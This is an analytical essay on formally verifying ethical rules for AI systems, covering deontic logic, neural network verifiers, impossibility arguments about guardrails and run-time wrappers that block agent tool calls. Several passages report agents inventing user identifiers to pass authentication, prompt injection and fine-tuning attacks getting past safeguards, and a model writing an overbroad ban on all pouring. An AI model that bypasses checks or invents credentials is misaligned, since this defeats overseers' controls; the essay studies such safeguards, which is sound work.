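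Drechsler and Plump acknowledge this dependence on labels, as in their example of the manipulative assistant, and compare it to hardware verification, where the proof does not cover mistakes in the model of a chip. Their demonstrator is a small C program that compares actions that someone has already labeled. They did not train a language model with their method, and uses such as turning the program's verdicts into training examples or removing bad actions before a model carries them out are still only proposals.

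One of these proposals would have a language model translate policy documents into formal properties for experts to approve. The smart home case is a reason to doubt that approval would be enough, since the home's rules misled even the experts who wrote them.

### Obligations, time and degrees

A ranking of this kind compares individual actions, but many ethical requirements concern the order of events. An agent may need permission before it does something dangerous, or may have to delete personal data after a task. Drechsler and Plump would write the first requirement as "always (dangerous action → authorised)", where "authorised" becomes true only after a person has given valid approval.

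Deontic temporal logic can express more because it combines operators for time with operators for obligation and permission. An act is forbidden when not doing it is obligatory. Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, use this logic to state requirements such as that a system always be fair. They used the Z3 solver to check five properties on data from COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and another five on data about loan applications. The COMPAS data failed three properties and the loan data failed two. They state that they checked recorded decisions rather than the models that produced them, and that this is not full model checking.

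Three of the loan properties are worth reading closely, because the formulas don't match their descriptions.

| Description | Formula or encoding | What it amounts to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system must give every applicant a decision | O(approved ∨ ¬approved) | true whatever the system does |
| Rejected applicants may appeal | "may appeal" is defined as "was not approved" | true by definition |
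| The system must not base decisions on sex | ¬P(female → approved) | every applicant ought to be a woman whose application fails |

The last line follows from Priya and Rao's definitions. ¬P(female → approved) means O¬(female → approved), and an implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So the formula is equivalent to O(female ∧ ¬approved). The data failed this property, but that is no evidence of discrimination. To forbid decisions based on sex, one has to compare applicants who differ only in sex, which a formula about a single applicant can't do.

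The other two loan properties roughly match their descriptions. The data passed one, because applicants with a high enough credit score or income received approval, but failed the other, because similar applicants did not always get the same decision. The logic can express sensible requirements, but a solver also accepts formulas with the wrong meaning, and precise notation can make such mistakes harder for people to see.

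Other researchers use the same family of logics. In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith built a prototype that model-checks an autonomous system's obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) applies deontic temporal logic to requirements taken partly from an ethics review of a study on people's financial data.

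In all these systems a label is either true or false. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) allows a label to be true to a degree between 0 and 1. In its case study, a patient refuses medication from a care robot. The robot takes ratings of the patient's illness and mental condition, converts them into degrees of truth for labels such as "high severity", and calculates the risk of harm. It accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if the risk is medium, and tries again at once if the risk is high.

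Dyoub and Lisi converted the 12 rules into a fuzzy Petri net, a graph of how the rules feed into one another, and found no missing links, contradictions, loops or duplicates. They then compared the rules with a reference model based on experts' views and found that the rules left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. The structural checks could not have revealed this omission, because the rules were consistent without it.

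After adding the missing factor, Dyoub and Lisi ran two numerical checks, each of which required a result above 0.7. In the first, the patient's condition was severe to degree 0.9, their mental state was bad to degree 0.8, and the relevant rule had a certainty of 0.9. The method multiplies the smaller degree by the certainty, which gives 0.72, so the check passed. The second check failed with a result of 0.64, so the model still contained an error. It is hard to know how seriously to take such margins, since the first check would also have failed if someone had set the rule's certainty at 0.87. So far, Dyoub and Lisi have programmed only the risk calculation.

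### Rules for frontier models in ordinary language

OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, a long document that sets out how they should behave. The October 2025 edition gives each instruction a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Root-level rules are at the top, and neither developers nor users can override them. Below them, in descending order, are OpenAI's system-level rules, instructions from developers who build products with the model, users' instructions, and guidelines. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a further update in August 2026, which mainly concerned other matters, such as conversations with teenagers and false premises.

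| | Aircraft agent (2016) | Formal raising | Model Spec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the ranking orders | principles, by how bad it is to violate them | principles, by priority | instructions, by authority |
| Rules that take absolute precedence | none | hard rules, if some option satisfies them | root-level rules |
| Conflicts at the same level | fewer violations win; otherwise the plans are equal | fewer violations win; otherwise the program reports a tie | inaction for root-level rules; otherwise usually the later instruction |
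| Who judges whether a rule applies | whoever annotates the plans | whoever supplies the labels | the model |

The Spec's levels depend largely on who gave an instruction, whereas the aircraft's depend on how serious a violation is. In the examples in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the hard safety rules take priority over a user's request for help making a bomb, but a user's request to be "roasted" generally takes priority over a default against abuse. OpenAI keeps the hard rules few and makes most defaults easy to override because it wants users and developers to have as much freedom as is safe.

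Under OpenAI's rules, a model should default to inaction when two root-level rules conflict. This works well if both rules are prohibitions, because doing nothing breaks neither, and OpenAI says its root-level rules are mostly prohibitive. It works less well for duties to act. OpenAI also commits to giving ChatGPT users easy access to safety-critical information, and a model that stays silent would break that commitment. Inaction may be the worst option when an aircraft's brakes have failed or a house is on fire, which is why Dennis and her colleagues wanted an agent that could choose the least bad plan.

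OpenAI partly shares the tradition's case for explicit rules. It says that a model could in theory work out many of the defaults from general principles, but that doing so on the fly is impractical and makes its behaviour less predictable. In 2025 it acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well models follow it. These tests serve the same purpose as checking that a program implements its rules, though they cannot cover every input.

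### One rule from the Model Spec as a formula

The Spec has a general rule for deciding which instructions a model should follow. An instruction does not apply if it conflicts with an applicable instruction at a higher level, if an instruction in a later message at the same level supersedes it, or if the model suspects that it is a mistake. As a formula, an instruction *i* applies if and only if all three of these hold:

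- ¬∃*j* (applies(*j*) ∧ level(*j*) > level(*i*) ∧ conflict(*i*, *j*))
- ¬∃*k* (level(*k*) = level(*i*) ∧ later(*k*, *i*) ∧ supersedes(*k*, *i*))
- ¬mistaken(*i*)

Here ¬∃*j* means "there is no instruction *j* such that". A program can apply the formula by starting with the root-level rules and working down. One can easily prove that a user's instruction never applies if it conflicts with an applicable root-level rule, however long the conversation is.

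The formula also exposes an ambiguity. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a report and then writes, "Forget the summary and give me another customer's home address." A higher-level privacy rule blocks the second request, but it's unclear whether the model should still write the summary. The Spec requires a higher-level instruction to be applicable before it can cancel another one, but it sets no such condition for a later instruction at the same level. Read literally, the Spec lets the blocked request cancel the summary, so the model has nothing left to do. If OpenAI added "applies(*k*)" to the second line, the model would write the summary. Either policy might be reasonable, but someone reading the prose could easily miss the choice between them.

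The formula doesn't capture the meaning of "conflict", "supersedes" and "mistaken". In the Spec, an instruction can conflict with either the letter or the implied intent of a higher-level instruction. Users can also override guidelines implicitly, as when a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. A programmer could list the requests that permit swearing, but would soon have to add sailors, football crowds and characters in novels who are in pain. Alternatively, the language model could judge whether there is a conflict, but then the formula would settle only the order of precedence and the harder decision would depend on an unverified model.

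Intent is just as hard to formalise when there is only one instruction. OpenAI warns of an assistant that deletes all of a user's files after being told to "clean up my desktop". The literal instruction doesn't rule this out, so the assistant has to know what people normally mean by it.

A fixed ranking, or total order, may also be too rigid, as Drechsler and Plump acknowledge. In their table, truthfulness ranks above privacy. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a colleague is pregnant, and the only options are to reveal the pregnancy or deny it. The ranking favours revealing it. If the designers put privacy first, the assistant will also lie to protect trivial private facts, such as someone's shoe size. Finer distinctions would help with these two cases, but the designers would have to anticipate the next ones. A language model that weighs both principles can treat the two cases differently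 without a separate rule for each, although nobody can be sure in advance that it will.

Rules lose much less of their meaning when formalized if software already records the facts they refer to. A payment system records whether a manager has approved a payment, so "never pay without approval" can become a formula with little change in meaning. Checking the formula still doesn't establish whether the manager understood what they were approving.

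## Do opacity, generality and open-ended inputs rule the approach out for frontier models?

A developer who has written a good rule still has to establish that the model follows it. A model checker did this for the aircraft agent and the NAO robot. Unlike those programs, frontier models have decision rules that nobody wrote, have no fixed task, and accept any text as input. Together, these differences rule out proving that a whole frontier model behaves ethically, at least with current methods. But opacity matters less than one might expect, and the number of possible inputs isn't the main problem with open-ended inputs.

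### Nobody wrote the rules

The checker could evaluate the formulas for the aircraft agent because the program stores beliefs and selected plans as explicit entries. A frontier model stores billions of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, and no particular weight records a belief that a field is empty. Nobody can state the aircraft formulas for such a model, so the tradition's proofs about why a system decided to act have no equivalent. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) treats this black-box decision-making as a fundamental challenge for certification. It tries to address the problem by matching variants of the transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, with simpler formal machines.

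However, a network that people can't interpret is still an exactly defined mathematical function, and one can prove things about a function without knowing why it has the values it has. Consider a network with one input *x*, which can be any number from 0 to 1. One neuron computes *a* = 2*x*, another computes *b* = *x*, and the output is *y* = *a* − *b*. (Most real neurons also turn negative results into zero, which makes no difference here.)

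The simplest verifiers track the range of each value through the network. Here *a* lies between 0 and 2 and *b* between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between −1 and 2. This proves that *y* is at most 2 for infinitely many inputs, without testing any of them.

It doesn't prove that *y* is never negative, although *y* always equals *x*. The ranges don't record that *a* and *b* rise together. A better method writes *x* as 0.5 + 0.5*e*, where *e* is between −1 and 1. Then *a* = 1 + *e* and *b* = 0.5 + 0.5*e*, so *y* = 0.5 + 0.5*e*, which lies between 0 and 1. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes both kinds of set. Plain ranges form a box, and expressions with shared terms like *e* form a zonotope, which takes more computation. Both can include values that the network never produces, so a proof can fail even if the property is true. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*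 (2021), a textbook, warns of "stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations" but says the approach works well in practice.

Opacity therefore rules out proofs about a model's reasons, but not proofs about its outputs. If a proof covered every input, the reasons would matter much less, because a model that never helps with fraud is safe in that respect whatever goes on inside it. The reasons matter in practice because people can check only some inputs and have to guess how the model will behave on the rest.

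### What verifiers can prove about networks

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well the best verification tools perform. Each problem specifies a network, an input condition, an output condition and a time limit. The tool has to prove that every input meeting the first condition produces an output meeting the second, or find a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

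| Network | Parameters | Property | Result for the winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | ten requirements on the advice | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | rewording doesn't change the class | 418 proved, 662 refuted |
| Power grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | limits on power and voltage hold within a tolerance | 62 proved, 6 refuted, 1 unsolved |
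| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | tiny changes to an image don't change its label | 123 proved, 77 unsolved |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | changes to pixels don't change an image's label | all 18 proved |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mainly weights. The largest network in the competition is VGGNet16, a 2014 design. Leading developers rarely publish the sizes of their frontier models, but even Mistral 7B, a small language model that runs on an ordinary computer, has 7 billion parameters. That is about 50 times as many as VGGNet16 and roughly 100,000 times as many as the vision transformers, which are the more relevant comparison because language models are transformers too. The team that proposed the transformer benchmark had already reduced the number of layers to make verification easier.

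One tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This might be a real advance, but the problems are unlikely to expose a verifier's mistakes, because the team had removed nearly all the images for which it could find a counterexample. The organisers penalised ACT for ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

Size is only part of the difficulty. The winner proved none of the 45 properties of three traffic-sign networks with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, though it found counterexamples to 36 of them. It also failed to solve 22 of 60 problems on image classifiers trained specifically to be robust.

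*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that current formal verification methods work only for small networks, but predicts that progress will make it possible to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. That seems plausible for properties like those in the competition. However, any such proof applies to only one set of weights, so a developer would have to repeat it after every update.

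The properties are also modest. Many concern only small changes to a single example. In one benchmark, the network must still recognise an object after the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof about small changes to one photograph doesn't cover any other photograph, and the two vision transformers mislabel about 40% of ordinary test images. Some benchmarks involve broader properties. In the "cersyve" set, the task is to determine whether a safety condition for a controller holds throughout its operating range. The winner settled all 12 problems, but those networks have at most 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

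### No fixed task

The designers of the aircraft agent could list the principles that mattered because the aircraft had one job. The ten ACAS Xu requirements also concern a single job. But a frontier model might help with both a tax return and a chemistry experiment, and no list covers everything that could go wrong. Even the full text of an answer may not be enough to judge whether it was acceptable, since the same paragraph about a poison could help a doctor or a murderer.

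This is a good argument against proving that a model is ethical in general, but a weaker one against proving individual properties, because some requirements don't depend on the task. For example, a model should treat two applicants who differ only in sex the same way, whether it assesses loan applications, job applications or anything else. Until 2026 the competition's standard format couldn't express properties that involve two runs of the same network, but a new version can. In one early set of results, tools tested 50 such properties of the aircraft networks, each requiring an output to move in only one direction as an input changes, and found counterexamples to all 50.

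Most requirements that can be stated exactly in terms of text are less interesting. "Never output this password" is precise, but a developer can enforce it by searching the output with a few lines of code, without proving anything about the model. The model could still spell the password backwards, and a rule against that starts to depend on meaning. "Never help anyone commit fraud" would be well worth proving, but nobody can write down which strings of text count as help with fraud. OpenAI can list root-level rules for a general-purpose model because it writes them in ordinary language and leaves the model to interpret them.

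A developer can also use a general model for a narrow job, and the properties to check then follow from the job. For example, someone who has a language model steer a taxi in a simulation knows that the taxi shouldn't run out of fuel.

### Any text as input

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. No computer will ever list that many, and frontier models accept much longer prompts. Even checking the NAO robot's choice among three tasks took days.

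This rules out listing the inputs, but the neural-network verifiers don't list them. VGGNet16 takes 150,528 pixel values, so if each can have 256 levels, there are about 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ possible images, far more than the number of prompts. Some of the VGGNet16 problems let every pixel value vary at once, and the winner proved them all.

These proofs are possible because each covers a set of images with a simple shape, a box around one photograph, and the images in a small enough box look the same to a person. Prompts with the same meaning don't form a box. Adding "not" to a request can reverse its meaning, and two requests for the same dangerous recipe may have no words in common. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* notes that researchers have yet to develop adequate mathematical models of tokens and changes of meaning. So nobody can describe the relevant set of prompts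 in a form that a verifier can use, and this would still be a problem if there were only a trillion prompts.

The sentence classifiers in the competition show how researchers try to get round this. Marco Casadio and three colleagues started with sentences such as questions about whether a chatbot is human, which it should answer honestly. They generated variants with misspellings, changed words and complete paraphrases, and used a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing all of a sentence's variants. The verifier must prove that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly.

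Ladner and colleagues report that the winner refuted 662 of these 1,080 properties. It's hard to know how bad this is, because a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence that a person could type. A proof also doesn't cover paraphrases that land outside the box. It applies only to the small network, with its 4,000 parameters, and not to the much larger one that turns sentences into numbers, which does most of the labelling before the verifier starts.

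A more modest aim is to bound the probability of a bad output. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for rare unsafe events, and points out that earlier methods for language models gave estimates with no guarantee of accuracy. Such a bound could help a developer who wants to know how often ordinary use will go wrong. It would be less reassuring about attackers, because they don't choose their prompts at random.

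### A model checker for a language model's decisions

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) avoids the problem of open-ended inputs by controlling every prompt. It gives language models simple tasks in simulated worlds and model-checks the results.

Their tool needs a formal model of the world, which lists its states, the actions available in each state and the probability of every outcome. It starts from the initial state and does the following:

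1. It writes the current state into a fixed prompt, such as a description of an icy lake followed by the player's position.
2. It sends the prompt to the language model and extracts an action from the reply.
3. It looks up which states that action can lead to, and adds any new ones to the list of states to explore.
4. When no unexplored states remain, it passes the result to Storm, a probabilistic model checker like PRISM.

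The tool does not inspect the inside of the language model, so the model's opacity doesn't matter, and its size matters only if it affects how long each reply takes. The tool also explores only the states that the model's choices can lead to. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that a model always gave the same reply to the same prompt.

They compared five small open models, with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, with programs that had learned the same tasks through trial and error (deep reinforcement learning). The table gives the probability of the bad outcome in each task.

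| Task | Bad outcome | Language models | Trial-and-error baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi | runs out of fuel | 0 for two models, 1 for three | 0 |
| Frozen Lake | falls into the water | 0.96 to 0.98 for four models, 0 for Mistral | 0.18 |
| Stock market | goes bankrupt | 0 for three models, 0.15 for Llama 3.2, no result for DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |

Mistral had no chance of reaching the goal in Frozen Lake, although its score looks excellent. The lake is a 4 × 4 grid with squares numbered from 0 to 15, row by row. The player starts at 0, the goal is at 15, and there are holes at 5, 7, 11 and 12. A move goes in the intended direction about a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. Mistral's choices could lead to only four states, too few to include the goal, which is at least six moves from the start.

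Mistral must have answered "up" in every square of the top row, because that is the only way to stay within four squares and never risk the water. The edge of the grid blocks the move, and the player slides harmlessly left and right. The proof that Mistral never falls in is correct, but a developer who checked only that property would have approved a player that never reaches the goal. Checking the probability of reaching the goal as well would have exposed this.

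The taxi scores also tell us little about how a frontier model would do. The prompt told the language models only to avoid running out of fuel by reaching the petrol station. It didn't mention the passengers, whom the baseline had learned to serve. DeepSeek-R1 gave two invalid answers, and the tool uses a default action when it can't extract one, so the model's score of 0 also depends on the prompt and the fallback rule. Gross and colleagues say that they wanted to demonstrate the method and had not tried to optimise the prompts.

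Speed may be a more lasting problem. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, took more than four hours on the Frozen Lake task, or about 15 minutes for each of the task's 17 states. It had not finished the stock market task after five hours.

"Memoryless" in the title means that the model receives only a description of the current state, with nothing about how that state arose. This is the most important restriction. A deployed AI agent usually has access to the conversation so far, the results of its earlier actions and perhaps its own notes, and any of these can change what it does next. A developer could add some history to the state, such as whether a manager has approved a payment. But if the agent reads the whole conversation, every different conversation is a different state. With just ten possible messages per turn, there are 10²⁰ conversations of 20 turns. The proof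 doesn't cover an attacker who wins an agent's trust over several messages.

The proof also covers only the exact wording of the prompts. Frozen Lake has at most 16 prompts, one for each square, and a developer who rephrased the instructions would have to run the check again. Someone also has to write an accurate model of the world, which is easy for a small frozen lake and much harder for a hospital. Within these limits, the method does model-check a language model's decisions, and a developer could use it to check an ethical property instead of one about fuel.

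### Does undecidability settle the matter?

Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that it is mathematically impossible to guarantee the safety of a superintelligent system. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, sets out the argument and replies to it.

The argument relies on the halting problem, the result that no procedure can determine for every program whether it eventually stops. For any harmless program *P*, one can write a new program that runs *P* and then does something unsafe. The new program does the unsafe thing exactly when *P* stops. A checker that could always tell whether a program will do something unsafe could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists. Alfonseca and colleagues add that a superintelligence should be able to run any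 program, so guaranteeing its safety would mean guaranteeing the safety of every program.

The reply is that engineers want to verify particular programs, not every program. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. The tradition has already produced proofs about particular programs. For example, the checker finished its search of the aircraft agent.

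The same reasoning applies to a language model by itself. If it reads and writes a limited number of tokens, it always stops, and one could in principle try every input. The problem is therefore decidable, though doing so would take impractically long.

CSER also replies that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This is less convincing now than it was in 2021, because developers deliberately let coding agents write and run programs. (The second-placed verifier at VNN-COMP was written with one.) Developers could still let an agent run a program only if a checker has proved it safe. The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but it allows one that sometimes can't decide. The drawback is that the agent can't run some harmless programs.

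### The proof about guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a more recent impossibility proof specifically about language models. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, he proves that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets the AI system to disregard them. The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931, which imply that any consistent theory that has finitely many axioms and includes arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Adding axioms to settle those statements leaves new ones undecided. Vassilev treats guardrails as a similar system of rules.

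The result can't hold for every guardrail. A filter that blocks all output is a finite rule, and no prompt gets past it. Nor can any prompt get a recipe for a weapon out of a program that can print only "yes" or "no". The theorem must therefore depend on the assumption that the system responds to open-ended language and that its guardrails judge what the language means. That assumption fits a frontier model with a content filter very well. Vassilev emphasises that the richness of language makes it ambiguous whether a prompt complies with a finite set of rules, and that there are limitless ways to hide a harmful purpose in plain text.

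The objection about open-ended inputs doesn't apply to a payment program that checks a database for a manager's approval. A prompt may cause the language model to request a payment, but the program never reads the prompt. As long as the model can't alter the database, no prompt can get a payment through without an approval, although an attacker might still deceive the manager into giving one.

Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that a successful prompt exists, and it gives attackers no way to find one. Vassilev advises developers to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails and prepare to limit the damage, until finding an attack takes more resources than attackers have. Help Net Security also cites a Stanford laboratory's finding that attacks that trained the models further got past the safeguards of Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and GPT-4o in 57%. Because these attacks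 changed the models' weights, they aren't evidence for a theorem about prompts, but they illustrate why a proof about one set of weights would no longer apply once someone changed the weights.

### Which proofs remain possible

The main obstacle to proving that a whole frontier model follows an ethical rule is that nobody can specify, in terms of tokens, which prompts and answers the rule covers. Generality makes this harder because there are more rules to specify and more situations for them to cover. Faster verifiers wouldn't solve either problem. Frontier models are also currently too large for proofs of properties that can be specified, such as equal treatment of two nearly identical applications, though better tools could change that. Opacity alone doesn't make such proofs impossible, and neither does undecidability when the model is fixed and its input and output are limited. However,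 Vassilev's theorem counts against any guarantee that relies on a filter for open-ended language.

None of this affects a proof about a separate component with written rules and a small set of possible inputs. Verifying how the aircraft agent compares plans would be no harder if a language model proposed and labelled them, but verifying the labels would be as hard as verifying the model.

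## Can a verified component keep an unverified language model within rules?

Language models act on the world mostly through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "send this email to these people with this attachment". A developer can put a separate program between the model and its tools and have it check each request before anything happens:

1. The model writes a tool call.
2. The program intercepts the call and translates it into symbols, such as "external recipient" and "confidential attachment".
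3. It checks the written rules against those symbols, often together with a log of earlier calls.
4. It lets the call through, changes it, asks a person to approve it, or blocks it.

Translating the call into symbols is the labelling step, and its reliability depends on where the symbols come from.

This design is close to the ethical governor that Arkin and his colleagues proposed for military aircraft. In both, a component with written constraints can veto an action, however another component produced it. But the aircraft agent of Dennis and colleagues chose the least bad of several complete plans, whereas a wrapper usually checks one tool call at a time, with no alternatives to compare. Most wrappers therefore use yes-or-no rules instead of a ranking. This works if doing nothing is acceptable, as it usually is when the proposed action is sending an email.

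The robots' planners also had no reason to bypass the ethical component. A language model may follow instructions that an attacker hid in a document (prompt injection), and if the component blocks an action, the model may try another way to get the same result.

### Checks before, during and after an agent acts

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* sorts methods by whether they help people write rules, check plans against rules or enforce rules, and by when the check takes place. In 15 of its 38 studies, the check happens before the agent acts, in 8 while it acts and in 6 afterwards. The rest fit none of these stages.

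A check before an agent runs can cover its whole plan. AgentProof, for example, checks a graph of the steps an agent could take, and more than half of the 18 workflows it checked failed a policy on human approval. But it needs a workflow fixed in advance, and many agents choose each step only after seeing the result of the last one. Checks after the run help with audits but can't prevent harm. Wrappers work at run time, so they can handle plans nobody has seen before, but they can't predict the consequences of a permitted step.

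Some run-time methods only give warnings. ProbGuard builds a statistical model from an agent's past runs and estimates when a violation is becoming likely. It reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65% in a study of household agents.

The evidence in this field is limited. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* gives its lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main claims, because each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

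### AgentSpec: rules without proofs

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a language for writing run-time rules. A rule consists of an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and an action to take if the conditions hold. One of their examples covers money transfers:

- Trigger: the agent is about to transfer money.
- Check: the recipient is not a family member.
- Enforce: ask the user to inspect the transfer.

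A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action or make the language model reconsider. Wang and colleagues define the meaning of the rules mathematically, but their evidence that the program applies them correctly comes from tests, not a proof.

In one test, a coding agent received risky instructions from 25 categories. It tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The figure rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent never wrote the requested flaw. Reviewers then judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run.

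The rules also stopped every hazardous task that a household robot agent would otherwise have carried out, such as pouring water on a laptop. This is a good result, but Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing, so it is little evidence of how well the rules would work against unforeseen hazards. The labels were also easy to get right. The pouring rule, for example, uses a list of objects that are allowed to get wet.

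Rules written by a language model were cruder. OpenAI's o1 turned a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant. Checking a rule took one to three milliseconds and an average run took 10 to 25 seconds, so speed was not a problem.

### VeriGuard: a proved function with unproved inputs

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) starts with a request in ordinary language, such as a ban on emails to addresses outside the company. A language model turns the request into a Python function and a set of formal conditions, and prompts the user to clarify anything ambiguous. After the function passes automatically generated tests, the program verifier Nagini tries to prove a statement of the form {*P*} *f* {*Q*}, which means that if *P* is true when the function *f* starts, *Q* is true when it finishes. For the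 email rule, *Q* might be "if any recipient is outside the company, the answer is deny".

At run time, a language model reads the agent's text and fills in the function's inputs, and nobody has proved anything about this step. In an example from the instructions for VeriGuard's policy writer, an agent has to email two people, but the text gives an address for only one. The example output contains both addresses, so one is a guess. If the email tool used a different address, the verified function would have checked the wrong one.

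Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard with four language models on a benchmark of attacks against agents. No attack succeeded, but none succeeded either when they simply asked a language model whether each action broke the policy. In a stage-by-stage test on Gemini 2.5 Flash, successful attacks fell to zero before the formal verification stage. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence that formal verification improved security, though it may be too easy to reveal a difference. VeriGuard's measurable advantage was that agents completed more tasks than with the language-model judge (63% against 40% for Gemini 2.5 Flash).

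How VeriGuard responded to a violation greatly affected how many tasks the agent completed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed no tasks when VeriGuard ended the whole task, and 45% when it blocked only the offending tool call. When VeriGuard also told the model which rule it had broken and asked for a new plan, the agent completed 63%. Asking for a new plan without blocking the call was less safe, because 12% of attacks succeeded.

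### LeanGuard: a proof for every history

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, come closest to the tradition's proofs. They write policies in Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs for a computer to check. A tool call goes ahead only if all of the following hold:

- at least one rule permits it
- it meets every requirement that applies
- no rule forbids it
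- the program can evaluate all of these rules without an error

Missing information leads to a refusal. Rules can also refer to the past, using temporal operators for "at the previous relevant event", "at some earlier time" and "ever since". For example, an agent may exchange a customer's order only if the customer has confirmed that exact exchange.

Sankar and colleagues used theorem proving to prove that, for every possible history, the program's decision matches the meaning of the policy in temporal logic. Theorem proving uses general arguments instead of searching states one by one, so they avoided the state explosion that limited the checks on the NAO robot. The program takes its facts from the company's database and its own log, so a model can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer agreed. The proof doesn't cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent. In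 the experiments, a separate language model simulated the customer's confirmations, and some were wrong.

| System and test | Harm without → with the wrapper | Tasks completed without → with the wrapper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentSpec, household robot agent | hazardous tasks carried out: 0 to 79%, depending on the hazard → 0 | 58.6% → 54.3% (safe tasks) |
| VeriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash under attack | successful attacks: 51.9% → 0 | 42.1% → 63.3% |
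| VeriGuard, Claude Sonnet 4 under attack | successful attacks: 49.9% → 0 | 89.0% → 85.1% |
| LeanGuard, customer service | forbidden calls that took effect: at least 33 → 0 | 72.7% → 70.9% |
| LeanGuard, read-only access | successful direct attacks: 57.9% → 5.9% | 53.1% → 12.5% (harmless tasks) |

In the customer service test, forbidden calls were rare even without LeanGuard, occurring in 28 of 1,390 runs. The drop in completed tasks was small enough to be due to chance when LeanGuard explained its refusals, but larger and statistically significant when it didn't.

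The large loss in the last row came from a policy that let agents read records but not change them. Most harmless tasks needed changes, so LeanGuard stopped them along with the attacks. This result resembles the proof that Mistral never falls into the water on the frozen lake, because an agent that can do very little is easy to keep safe. The telecom tasks are better evidence, since they rarely needed changes. On those tasks, success on harmless tasks stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55% to 2%.

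*The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports much worse results for two fairly small open models on airline and retail tasks. The wrapper stopped up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but in most settings the models completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. The models often invented user identifiers to get past authentication. They seldom recovered after a refusal. The recovery rate was 21% for one model on simpler tasks and almost zero on complex retail tasks.

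This drawback seems avoidable. A wrapper that checks identifiers against a database, as LeanGuard does, should catch many invented ones. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes another solution, Agent-C, which runs a logic solver while the model is writing a tool call and steers the model towards a compliant one. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

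### An email agent and a confidential file

Suppose an organisation's email agent must never send a confidential file to anyone outside. In temporal logic, for every file *f* and recipient *r*:

G¬(send(*f*, *r*) ∧ confidential(*f*) ∧ external(*r*))

The monitor can check this rule one email at a time:

1. Intercept the email, then list every attachment and every recipient, including the members of mailing lists.
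2. Look up the recorded label of each attachment. If it has no label, treat it as confidential.
3. Look up each recipient in the staff directory. Treat anyone who isn't there as external.
4. If any attachment is confidential and any recipient is external, block the email and explain why. Otherwise, send exactly the email that passed the check.

The proof is by induction. Before the agent sends anything, it hasn't broken the rule. Each email that the monitor lets through leaves the rule unbroken, so no sequence of emails, however long, can break it, regardless of how the model behaves. If managers may approve exceptions, the rule becomes G(send(*f*, *r*) ∧ confidential(*f*) ∧ external(*r*) → Once approved(*f*, *r*)), where "Once" means "at some earlier time". The monitor then also needs a log of approvals.

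This guarantee is firm if the organisation's software records whether each file is confidential. But the agent might copy the contents of a confidential file into a new file labelled as public. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that run commands on a computer. It first runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, much as the consequence engine simulated a robot's moves. It holds back network requests, identifies which files the command read and wrote, and makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows them.

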